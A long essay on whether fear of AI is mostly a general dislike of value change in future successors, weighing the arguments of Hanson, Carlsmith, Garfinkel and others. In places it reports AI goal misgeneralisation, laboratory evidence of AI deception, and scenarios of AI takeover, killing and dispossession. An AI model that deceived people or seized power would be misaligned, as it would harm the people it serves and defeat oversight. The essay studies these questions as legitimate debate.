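# Is Fear of AI Different from Fear of Future Value Change?

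## The two fears and how they could be told apart

Fear of artificial intelligence (AI) refers loosely to several worries about machines that may match or outdo people at most tasks. The central worry in the AI safety debate is that such machines will have goals that conflict with human goals, and enough power to win. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that most of this fear is a much older dislike of a future run by descendants with different values. He has put the idea to several opponents in debates that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. His critics answer that AI differs from descendants in important ways.

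A grandmother is dismayed by her grandchildren's morals. They have stopped going to church, they answer back, and they treat marriage as one option among several. She doesn't expect them to hurt her, but she minds that people like them will run the world when she is gone. A researcher who trains AI systems expects that one of them will some day pursue a goal nobody chose, with more skill than anyone can match. His own grandchildren's values may not trouble him at all. Both people fear a future controlled by others, so their fears can seem alike. The question is whether the researcher's fear is a different kind of fear or the same as the grandmother's, but about AI.

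He has in mind a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. Definitions differ on whose intentions count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment relative to a party, so a system is aligned to its developers if it pursues the objectives they intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a system could obey its makers perfectly and still count as misaligned with everyone else. The report also describes an experiment that shows how an unintended goal can arise. Researchers trained an AI agent on game levels in which a coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent passed it and went to the old spot.

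The grandmother's complaint is about value drift, which is change in what a society or its successors care about that comes from circumstance and competition more than from argument. Successors are whoever holds most of the power in the future, whether human descendants or AI systems. Her grandchildren left the church because they grew up richer, in a city, among people who did not go, not because they reasoned their way out of it. A general aversion to value change is the dislike of a future whose inhabitants hold different values, whoever or whatever they are. Someone who has it should mind value drift in grandchildren and in machines about equally. AI-specific fear is the part of a person's fear of AI that would remain if that person expected human descendants to change their values just as much.

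One of Hanson's debates contains a rough example of the leftover fear. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value. Yet in Lantz's paraphrase, he says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He accepts values very different from his own as long as humans hold them, and he still fears AI just as much.

### What people fear when they fear AI

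In an essay reconstructing Hanson's view, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two fears that usually occur together. One is that AIs will kill everyone, or at least seize property and overthrow governments. The other is that AIs will pursue values that leave the future nearly worthless. A fuller list would add the loss of power, change that comes too fast, and dislike of machines as such. Most of these could apply to human descendants too, though not to the same degree.

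Of the harms people fear, being killed seems the least likely to come from descendants, though it is possible. Hanson points out in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have always eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with ancestors who were still alive. Yet few grandparents fear that their descendants will kill them. Whether they are right to fear AI more depends on what would restrain an AI that held most of the power.

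Losing power, on the other hand, happens to every generation. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that humanity has much control of its future to lose. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace foraging or that slavery would become common, and he argues that no generation really gets to choose what comes next as long as competition stays strong. One of the more precise versions of the worry he proposes is that even the most powerful people would have unusually little influence over their own lives. He compares this to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulation. Those people may have about as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had, but they certainly have much less control over their own lives. That loss goes well beyond what ageing parents ordinarily suffer. Garfinkel thinks it could happen even with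 AI systems that behave roughly as their users intend.

Humans as well as machines could bring about a future worth little by our standards, if human values changed enough. Carlsmith grants this, and concludes that anyone who cares about the future having value would then have a reason to steer both. But it is hard to say which changes are losses. A common test is endorsement on reflection, meaning that a person would approve of the change if they had full information and thought carefully. Carlsmith's example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. If someone could talk with him and convince him that slavery is wrong, then its abolition was no loss even by his own standards. The grandmother might or might not change her mind about marriage in the same way.

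Fast change is a problem whoever our successors are. Hanson tells Mowshowitz that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, whereas doubling took 1,000 years a few hundred years ago and a quarter of a million years 20,000 years ago. A person might accept a change over five centuries but dread the same change over five years, because they would live through the faster change and have something to lose, while the slower one would mostly affect a world they will never see.

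That leaves dislike of machines as such, the one part that does not carry over to human descendants. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes some of the fear to people who "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind". This would be partiality, which means favouring one's own kin, species or kind of mind because it is one's own. Carlsmith denies that partiality motivates the most worried writers, who are generally happy to care about the welfare of a sentient AI and do not mind that it runs on silicon. His claim is about a fairly small group, and the wider public may be different. A fear can also be specific to AI without being well founded, as it is for someone who simply cannot stand robots.

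### Object, cause and justification

Asking whether the two fears are "really the same" can mean asking whether they have the same object, whether they have the same psychological cause, or whether they are equally justified. The answers can easily differ. An anxious man may fear both flying and the lump on his neck. These fears have different objects and perhaps a common cause in his temperament, but the fear of the lump is better justified, because the lump may need a doctor and the flight is almost certainly safe. So even if psychologists showed that the grandmother and the researcher share a temperament that makes them fear strange futures, that would not settle whether either of them is right.

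Philosophers call an attempt to close that gap a genealogical debunking argument. Srinivasan (2015), in *Genealogy of Belief*, describes it as reasoning from a premise about what caused our beliefs to a negative conclusion about their standing. Such arguments are common in the debate on AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes two speakers who attribute the public's fear to fiction and culture, and one who attributes talk of existential risk to male status anxiety. Six others complain of complacency and denial, so both sides explain their opponents' views psychologically. Garfinkel offers a gentler version, suggesting that people who study existential risks may worry about AI more than about other dangers mainly because it is so hard to analyse, and nothing ever reassures them. He adds that this would not make them irrational.

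Logic textbooks call judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy. The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who saw benzene's ring shape in a dream and then confirmed it by experiment, so the dream is no objection to his belief. But origins sometimes matter, and the philosopher McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, uses a car to show when. A driver believes that the tank is full because the gauge reads full. If a friend finds a severed wire between the tank and the gauge, the driver loses his reason for the belief but gains no reason to think the tank is empty. McBrayer calls this undercutting. If the friend instead finds that the factory fitted the float the wrong way, so that the gauge reads full whenever the tank is empty, the driver gains a reason to think the tank is empty. This discovery rebuts the belief as well as undercutting it.

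Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why rebuttal of this kind is rare. We can conclude that a belief is false from its source only if that source is wrong more often than right. Most bad ways of forming beliefs are haphazard rather than reliably wrong. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time.

In the case of AI, a general aversion to value change would usually act like the severed wire. If a person expects disaster only because he feels dread, and any strange future would have produced the same dread, then the dread is not evidence about AI. He should look for better evidence, but he has not learned that AI is safe. If he also has arguments and test results, he is in Kekulé's position and must weigh those.

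Whether a critic could go further and show that alarms of this type are usually false depends on how the type is defined. McBrayer warns that there is no agreed way to draw the boundaries of a belief-forming process, and without boundaries there is no track record to consult. Fear of AI fits two types: alarm at new machines, which may well have a poor record, and alarm at the arrival of more powerful strangers, which has a better one because such strangers conquered many peoples.

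Origins matter in another way to onlookers who treat the fear itself as a sign of danger. Say that a poll finds most of the public afraid of AI. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence,

odds that AI is dangerous, after the poll = odds before × P(poll result if dangerous) ÷ P(poll result if safe)

If any vivid picture of a changed future would frighten people, the poll result is about equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, so it should not change anyone's mind. If the result were twice as likely in a world where AI is dangerous, the odds that AI is dangerous would double. McBrayer discusses the same reasoning about religion: if belief in gods would be widespread whether or not gods exist, its popularity is not evidence that they exist. He calls this a hollow victory, since hardly any believers give the number of believers as a reason for their belief.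 AI researchers do not usually base their case on polls either.

We can also ask where the grandmother's belief in moral decline comes from. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants rated people today as less moral than people 100 years ago. After a conversation with an AI confined to the world of 1930, the gap on a measure of moral compliance shrank from 1.05 points to 0.23. After a conversation with a modern AI, it shrank only from 0.86 to 0.65. On the study's main measure, the change came from lower ratings of people in the past, while ratings of people today did not change significantly. The belief in moral decline thus seems to rest partly on a flattering picture of earlier generations, which is a poor guide to whether morals have declined.

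How much the source of the fear should count depends on the quality of the direct evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most alarmed writers on AI, argues in *The Genetic Fallacy* that an idea's source matters until the evidence is clear-cut, as it is for the structure of benzene. The evidence on AI is not clear-cut. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-replication, in systems released up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which in their usage is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. A good explanation of what causes the fear would therefore carry some weight.

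### What each hypothesis predicts

If fear of AI is mostly fear of the future, surveys and experiments should produce different results than if it is mostly specific to AI.

| What to look at | Mostly fear of the future | Mostly specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other deep changes, such as genetic engineering of humans | Fear of AI rises and falls with fear of these | Many people who fear AI welcome other new technologies |
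| Attitude to change in general | Fear of AI is strongest in people who dislike change | Fear of AI is about as common in people who like change |
| Facts about AI systems | News about control and behaviour makes little difference | Fear grows with signs of deception and shrinks with signs of control |
| Human descendants with equally strange values | People fear them about as much as AI | People fear them clearly less |

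Only the row on facts can distinguish a fear of AI that follows the evidence from a dislike of machines. A person who just dislikes machines would look AI-specific on every other row, but no test result would calm him. Someone whose fear follows the evidence should feel somewhat worse on learning that Uuk and colleagues found several independent laboratory demonstrations of deception by AI systems. He should feel somewhat better on learning that the strongest study they reviewed counted against situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. He might then feel worse again, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading models are starting to show instances of it reliably in outside tests. A person with only a general aversion to value change would feel much the same throughout.

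Each of the predictions could hold for more than one reason. Fear of AI could go together with fear of engineered viruses because a person dislikes change, or because he has read up on both. The link between knowledge and fear is also hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that only 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (using AI systems to oversee other AI systems) agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, against 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Knowledge may have made the first group more worried, or they may have learned the term because they were already worried.

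A person can have both fears. A woman might rate her fear of AI successors at 8 out of 10 and her fear of human successors with equally changed values at 5. Three of her points would then be specific to AI, and she would feel the other five about any future with such changed values. Her neighbour might answer 8 and 1. A poll that asked only about AI would count them as the same, and an average of their answers to both questions would describe neither person. Groups could also differ in this way. Safety researchers who spend their days watching models misbehave and voters who have read one alarming article may give the same answer for unrelated reasons.

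## The argument that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future

Hanson made this argument in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT got many people imagining a world full of talking machines. He starts from three premises: human cultures are very plastic, they have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours, whether or not anyone builds AI. They would be "unaligned", the term safety researchers use for machines. They would also be stronger than we are, and might arrive while we are still alive.

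For the first two premises he relies on anthropology and history. In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, he describes how foragers became farmers and took on values that suited farming, such as obedience and respect for rank. Growing wealth has since relaxed the pressure to hold those values, and people have partly returned to forager ones. They defer to a boss at work, like farmers, but in their free time they turn to the travel, art and looser sexual morals that he associates with foragers. In his account, values spread because the cultures that held them lasted, grew and attracted imitators, and argument had little to do with it.

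The AI researcher Katja Grace, one of Hanson's opponents, suspects that most of what changed was means, and that core values such as experiencing happiness stayed the same. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also asks how she would identify which values are core. A hip hop fan might not mind losing one song if hip hop survived, or losing hip hop if music survived, or even losing music if people still enjoyed something as difficult and expressive. Hanson can find no principle for where to stop. Grace replies that she has a reason to preserve whatever she does value. That seems a good answer, because a fan can be sure that a world with nothing of the kind has lost something, even without being able to say exactly where the loss begins.

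The forecast of faster change makes the matter urgent. At fifty times today's speed, the economy would double in under four months. If values also changed fifty times faster, a person would see as much change in 30 years as would take 1,500 years at today's rate. Garfinkel agrees that technology has driven social change far more than random drift has. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still between 10,000 BC and AD 1000, the average society would have changed less than half as much. But he thinks that human biology gives people very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share those biases. So one can accept that technology changes human values and still doubt that it will change them without limit.

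### Three differences from a sudden takeover

Hanson compares this default future with the sudden takeover, or "foom", and grants three differences. In a takeover, our successors come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, and the change comes much faster. A single AI is also less likely than a world of competing agents to respect the property of the humans it has overtaken.

He thinks the first difference hardly matters, and explains why in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay for the magazine Quillette. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and that person's descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. Developers, he argues, are now giving AIs our laughter, friendship, markets and law so that they can live among us, and those AIs will pass these things on to the AIs they help to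 build. He concludes that AIs are literally our descendants. Much of this argument depends on his definition of "genes", and a reader who accepts the definition can still question how much of our culture AIs will inherit. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours.

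On speed, Hanson (2025) replies in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that cultural change without AI should be pretty fast too. He also sees no reason to care about clock time rather than how much happens to those who live through it. If fast-thinking minds pack ten centuries of experience into ten years, then by their own reckoning their values took ten centuries to change. That measure is fair to those minds, but a retired teacher living beside them still has only ten years to adapt. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that people would accept a change of 1 percent per generation, even if it added up to a very different world. Aaronson worries more about an abrupt takeover, partly because it leaves less opportunity to influence whatever replaces us. Hanson says that many people, when pressed, give up on speed and admit that what really bothers them is that the AI will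 be different, in which case foom only makes a distant future arrive sooner.

The third difference is the hardest to dismiss. Hanson files it under property rights, but in the scenario he describes, the AI kills everyone. He does not think human descendants guarantee anyone's safety either. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* points out that working adults could kill all the retirees today and take their assets. He argues that they are deterred mainly by the threat of punishment, along with the worry that whoever starts one such grab may be the target of the next, and that AIs would face the same incentives. But working adults run the courts and police that protect retirees, and many of those adults have parents among the retirees. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that law would still restrain AIs once they held most of the hard power.

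Hanson also ran a poll on the comparison. He reported that most respondents worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because they presumed that such humans must still share far more of our values, but that they couldn't explain much about why. He takes this as a sign that the difference is felt more than thought out. He may be right, but people often know things they can't explain. Most English speakers can hear that "the red big ball" is wrong, for example, but few can say why. Some of his opponents can also give a reason. Mowshowitz trusts human successors because of how biological humans in particular work, which is close to Garfinkel's point about biases. Hanson reasonably asks all of them how sure they are that human descendants, even in a world changing fifty times as fast, would be much less likely than AIs to kill their elders. Anyone who thinks AIs are much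 more dangerous than those descendants must believe this.

In September 2025 Hanson used the same comparison against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They argue, in Hanson's paraphrase, that the process that shapes a mind tells us little about what it will want later. Just as it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like the sweetener sucralose, we can't predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and killing us would make it easier to get most of the things it might want. Hanson objects that this argument proves too much, because selection will also shape future humans, and by the same reasoning they too will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker.

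Hanson's objection works only if that conclusion about humans is plainly false. If it is false because something constrains human descendants, Yudkowsky and Soares can ask whether the same thing would constrain an AI. Hanson's other doubts seem stronger because they apply to AI directly. He thinks we can learn something from training about how an AI will later behave, and he expects a long period in which people can watch what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

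### The charge of "othering"

To "other" a group is to see it as different and treat it with suspicion. Hanson came to think othering explains much of the disagreement about AI. He had heard that AI experts and skilled forecasters, after discussing four major risks at length, still disagreed widely only about AI, so he invited people on all sides to record conversations with him. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he proposes that a single factor, how much people favor humans over AIs, explains who worries about AI.

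Hanson compares people who favour humans over AIs with people who are partial to their own race or nation. Partial people tend to think well of their own side and badly of the other, and to believe that each side has an essence. He says those who favour humans expect human values to change slowly and within limits, and credit today's peace to goodwill more than to law, while they expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring. These opinions are about different things, and Hanson thinks it would be puzzling for the same people to hold them all unless partiality were the reason.

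The pattern would be less puzzling if people reasoned from one belief to the others. Someone who believes that biology fixes most of what humans value will expect human change to stay within limits, and will expect a mind without that biology to be strange and to need watching. She may then favour humans because of these expectations, without any prior loyalty to them. Hanson concedes that causes can run in both directions. He also drew the pattern from his impressions of these debates, so it is a hypothesis for a survey to test.

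Hanson's explanation of this partiality is more original. A person who promotes her family or region usually helps to spread her own genes or ideas, so he calls these groups "fertile factions". Promoting her own generation against later ones spreads neither. He gives the example of someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space might one day grow rich and dominate those who stayed. Every human gene is now on Earth, and settlers would only carry them further, so the supposed rivals are the person's own descendants. Hanson sees AIs as settlers in a larger space of possible minds. He thinks evolution made us loyal to certain factions, and our minds have stretched this into a general rule that the stranger the rival, the stronger the loyalty. AI seems about as strange as a rival can be, so this rule would make our loyalty to humans especially strong.

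Hanson calls hostility to AI "a huge evolutionary mistake". Using contraception is also an evolutionary mistake, and that gives couples no reason to avoid it. But if Hanson's theory is right, a person's horror of AI is poor evidence that AI is bad, because the feeling does not depend on whether it is. He adds that moral philosophers already distrust intuitions that favour one's own group. Applying the same standard to himself, he says that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him less horrified by deviant ways of thinking, and that this does not obviously make him wrong. These points about intuitions do not weaken arguments about how training works or who would hold power.

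Carlsmith accepts that wariness of difference has an ugly history, but denies that it is always prejudice. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people and is about to get a lot of power, it is reasonable to fear him for that difference. Ethics in general depends on drawing lines, or we could not explain why a person may own a laptop but not a slave. Whether fear of AIs is prejudice therefore depends on whether they are different in Bob's way or only unfamiliar.

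A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that the charge of othering AIs has some merit he overlooked. People who other a group tend to see its members as all alike and united. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they never do, because they don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might have no more solidarity than clever people do, and each additional AI that heard of a plot could expose it. Many takeover stories do treat a large number of AIs as a single character. Another commenter replies that this argument assumes a good supply of well-aligned AIs, without which humans might lose just as badly to AIs that never united.

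### From value drift to cultural drift

Hanson has become more pessimistic about drift in human values since he first wrote about it. His list *My Culture Posts* begins with "On Value Drift", from February 2018, in which he saw no obvious limit to how far human values could move and no reason for people who worried about drift to focus on AI. In September 2019 he said in AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk. The list has only one other post from before October 2023, but more than fifty from then until February 2025, with titles like "Our Big Oops".

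In the 2023 debate with Grace, his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances, but by July 2024 he was no longer confident of this. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he argues that, compared with a few centuries ago, norms now change faster within cultures, selection among cultures is much weaker, and there is much less variety to select from. When the world had many small, separate cultures, one that adopted a ruinous norm could die out while the rest survived. When a norm spreads across a single global culture, few other cultures remain to compare it with, or to take over if the norm proves ruinous.

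The main symptom he cites is falling fertility. He expects it to shrink the population and halt innovation, after slightly more progress than half a century would have brought at earlier rates. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he expects today's dominant culture to be eclipsed in a few centuries by small, fertile, insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), who have long doubled in number every two decades.

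Hanson now fears cultural drift. He told an audience in 2024 that he was "scared", according to a summary of the talk, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*. In the opening passage of *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he sees his culture as broken and feels "betrayed and adrift". *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (Hanson 2024) attributes this fear to fast change in norms that reason mostly does not drive. He had made the same point about reason in 2023, but it did not seem to alarm him then.

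Unlike the grandmother, who minds that her grandchildren's values differ from her own, he fears that nothing weeds out the values that will ruin them. He would probably accept very strange values if they had survived real competition, so he can fear drift among humans and stay calm about AI without contradicting himself. But in 2023 he reassured Mowshowitz by pointing to a long record of competition steering change, and he now thinks that competition among cultures has largely broken down, which weakens that reassurance.

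Hanson is a counterexample to any simple rule that people who fear value change will fear AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that human-level AI, or computer emulations of human brains, will arrive before our civilisation falls. He thinks capitalism could select among cultures strongly enough to end the drift, and people seem more willing to let it run the world of AIs than to let it run more of the human world. This could fail if people loved AIs enough to protect them from the market, or hated them too much. He was still making his cases about AI and cultural drift in the autumn of 2026, in the blog posts "Don't Other AIs" (25 September) and "Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift" (4 October).

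### Whether anyone was ever in control

Garfinkel doubts that any generation has chosen its future, which brings him close to Hanson. He thinks "losing control" is a confusing name for what might go wrong, and two of his clearer versions of the worry concern future people. The first is that they might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. The second is that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle its own course for the first time. He compares the second with the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear weapons that failed because of politics, not the design of the bombs.

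He adds in a footnote that missing the chance is bad only if the generation that took it would have chosen something better than the default, which a generation of zealots might not have done. One reader offers a stronger version of the worry. If AI is about to take control of the future one way or another, then shaping that AI is people's first and last chance to take control.

Garfinkel says that the AI transition could still turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of foragers. He treats how good the outcome is and how free we are to choose it as separate questions. People with no say over which of two outcomes they get may still have good reason to fear one more than the other.

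### From equal drift to equal fear

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill us and to leave the future worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism. The second step requires both that AIs are more like us than worriers think and that future humans are less like us. Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs is under-argued. He takes the claim about humans more seriously and grants all of it for the sake of argument.

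Carlsmith replies that if human values would drift until future people were as alien to us as a "paperclipper", the safety debate's stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, we would have a reason to steer humans as well as AIs. If people who lock only their front door learn that burglars use both doors equally, most will start locking the back door rather than stop locking the front. To conclude that we should fear AI less, Hanson therefore needs a further premise, that our present calm about human descendants is the correct response to drift. His later writing on culture makes that premise harder for him to use.

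Hanson could still be right in one way. Suppose a woman gives a score of 100 to a future run on values she would endorse. She expects a score of 80 if humans stay in control and 10 if AIs take over, so preventing a takeover is worth 70 points to her. Hanson then persuades her that value drift will bring the human future down to 10 as well. Her opinion of AIs hasn't improved, but preventing a takeover would now gain her nothing by itself, because the future would score 10 under humans too. If she could steer both humans and AIs towards values she endorses, she would gain 90 points. So expecting drift gives her a reason to do more if human values can be steered, and a reason to give up on the far future if they can't. Either way, she can still fear for her own life, since, as Carlsmith notes, drift among her great-grandchildren has no bearing on whether an AI kills her.

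### What the ancient Greeks would think

Hanson often points out that we exist because our ancestors did not know how strange the future would get and did not join forces to stop it. Surely we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of everyone who came after them. Carlsmith agrees that we are glad but thinks this proves nothing, because almost any creature is glad that the process that made it did not make something with other values instead. If we accidentally created a race that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would also be glad that we had been careless.

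He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If Aristotle could have been talked out of defending slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards in preventing its abolition. One merit of this test is that some futures pass it and others, such as a future of suffering-maximisers, fail.

Hanson and Mowshowitz disagree about how a visitor from the ancient world would judge ours. Mowshowitz thinks the average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock, admire our health and houses, and come to endorse most of our values. He says much ancient religion was a bargain, and that people would stop worshipping Apollo once they saw no practical reason to continue. Hanson replies that such a visitor would be appalled that we neglect the gods and our family lines, answer back to our elders, and put romance before duty to family. He argues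 that few people in the past saw their attitudes to marriage, nation or war as only a means to an end, so they would not drop them when the need passed.

Carlsmith presses Hanson on why we should accept a future that would horrify us. If reason had little to do with the change from Greek values to ours, the Greeks might well be horrified by us even after full reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our own descendants in the same way. Hanson still wants us to leave the future alone, as the Greeks did, but it is hard to see why we should be pleased with an outcome we would hate even after fully understanding it. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. If so, human value drift is less of a threat than Hanson says, and the comparison with AI is weaker.

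The test is hard to run. Aaronson imagines Plato living among us for a decade, by which time our world might seem ordinary to him. But people who spend ten years in a new country often pick up its morals from company and convenience, which is drift rather than reflection. Our own impression is also unreliable. History seems to us to lead towards the values we hold, but it would seem that way to anyone at the end of any path, even a random one. In an October 2026 post, "Mistaking Context for Virtue", Hanson returned to the subject and imagined giving elites from the year 1700 today's technology, wealth and knowledge.

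### Steering our descendants

Even if we had good reason to want our descendants to share our values, it might be wrong to make sure they do. Hanson thinks it would be unfair, since we chose much of what we became, and he asks why they should not choose too. He compares it to people in 1960 deciding what all later computers could be like. He does approve of parents shaping their children, and he wants a balance between our control over the future and our descendants' control over it.

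Carlsmith shares the discomfort, but he thinks it is confused to describe it as a worry about brainwashing future people. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that creates Bill, a man with ordinary moral principles. This does not brainwash Sally, because she never existed. The same goes for people who are not yet born. Carlsmith admits that AI is a harder case, since developers today do not create a mind from scratch with the right values, and their training methods raise more serious worries about brainwashing.

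Hanson also doubts that values can be held in place. Places that forbid change lose to places that allow it, so only something like a world government could stop the drift, and humanity has little experience of running one. He told Mowshowitz that aligning AIs well enough for the near future looks easy, but that guaranteeing their values forever looks impossible. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* is more hopeful about AI. It argues that people could probably solve alignment adequately with enough time and effort, though it leaves open whether they will. Developers can test an AI in many simulated emergencies and may one day read its thoughts directly, which no one can do with a grandchild. If AIs are easier to steer than people, it makes sense to put more effort into steering AI, even if both would otherwise drift equally far.

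Hanson worries most about stagnation. He fears that the world will agree to forbid every strange path, as he thinks it did with nuclear power, and so never leave the solar system and slowly decay. Once colonists set off for another star, no authority at home could control them, so a civilisation that wanted to keep its values would have to stop its people from leaving. He also expects that any creature whose values could never change would be worse for it.

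This is a strong objection to freezing values, but few of Hanson's opponents want to freeze them. Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues against aiming for a specific utopia because we don't know enough about what the best future is. Hanson himself now wants to steer cultural change to some extent. One remedy he likes for cultural drift is futarchy, a form of government guided by betting markets, tied to a sacred long-term goal. In his October 2026 post "Directed Culture Trials", he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless we find new ways to drive adaptation. Unlike Carlsmith, he would have people steer for survival rather than by what they would approve of after careful thought.

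### Successors we might accept

Some people go further than Hanson and would be content for AIs to inherit the world. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, have declared that they have no affinity for biological humans. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* defends a milder position. Barnett would bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, just as he would give some to human children who don't share his exact values. He finds it arbitrary to favor human values over AI values, and notes that he respects the rights of many people whose values he strongly disagrees with.

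The comparison with children is good but limited, because our tolerance of other people's values depends partly on how much power they have. We tolerate a neighbour with dreadful values partly because he has only one vote and one house, but everyone would have reason to care about his values if he were about to own the whole country.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), first thought that the disagreement between Page and Musk could not be resolved. Then he found he could take either side, depending on which AIs he pictured. In one scenario, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember us fondly, and have their own art and political squabbles. In the other, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips, including the records of our history, because they contain useful atoms. He expects something in between. Before accepting AIs as successors, he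 would want to know whether they were conscious, were separate individuals, and cared about art and philosophy.

Alexander does not expect humans to escape the choice by merging with their machines. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a human grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period of useful teamwork with AI to end before a true merger is possible.

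Hanson has conditions too, though loose ones. He told Mowshowitz that a universe of vast uniformity would disappoint him, and that he would regret AI only if the outcome seemed worse to him than humanity living some years longer and then dying out. Daniel Faggella has made an interview series on what would count as a "worthy successor", and titled Hanson's episode "A Successor Must be Adaptive". In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause our extinction, but thinks it possible that such an AI would preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity and be our worthy descendant.

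Alexander still feels some resistance when every condition is met. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, with hopes and dreams of their own. He would fight them anyway, and bets that even Page would. He doesn't think this makes him a specieist, any more than Native Americans would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks that rights to life, liberty and property are enough to justify fighting back, and he would be most willing to accept AIs that did not want to replace us by force. The same condition applies to human heirs, since a grandmother might forgive her grandchildren for leaving the church but not for planning to kill her and take her house.

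## What is said to make AI values a special case

Hanson's critics answer that AI may have properties that human descendants lack. An AI might kill people who are alive now or take what they own. It might feel nothing, want things that no human would ever want, and change the world within one lifetime. Power might concentrate in a single system or in many copies of it. An economy of AIs might not need people, and the result might be impossible to reverse.

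A substitution test helps show which of these properties matter. We imagine human descendants who have a given property and ask whether the worry remains. If our great-grandchildren had metal limbs and hearts but otherwise lived much as we do, we might find them odd, but we would have little reason to fear them. So being made of metal is not much of a reason to fear an AI either. By contrast, we would fear flesh-and-blood great-grandchildren who planned to poison the water supply as much as a machine with the same plan.

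If people would worry just as much about grandchildren who had the same troubling property as AIs, Hanson can say that the worry was never about AI as such. His critics can answer that this hardly matters if AIs are much more likely than grandchildren to have that property. Similarly, a house cat the size of a tiger would frighten people as much as a tiger does, but no such cats exist. Most of the disagreement is about how likely AIs and grandchildren are to have the property.

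### Killing and dispossession

The fear that successors will kill us applies easily to human descendants as well as AIs, and Hanson does not claim that human successors are harmless. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the post that set out his argument, he hopes that improved descendants would let older minds retire and live off their investments, but warns that this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's rate.

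There are reasons to think an AI would be more likely than a human faction to wipe out everyone else. A human faction that seized everything would still need air, farmland and a bearable climate, and most of its members would have relatives on the other side. An AI would need only electricity and hardware.

Hanson replies that the organisations that build AIs have good reason to test and monitor them, because they bear most of the losses from failures. He expects the worst failures to look like military coups, or like managers stealing from a firm's owners. Where outsiders might suffer more than the firm, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He wrote this in 2023, when most AIs did a task when told to, and his argument becomes less reassuring as AIs act on their own for longer. Liability also deters poorly when the harm would be large enough to destroy the courts that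 award damages, though an insurer who had to set a price in advance would still have a reason to look for the danger.

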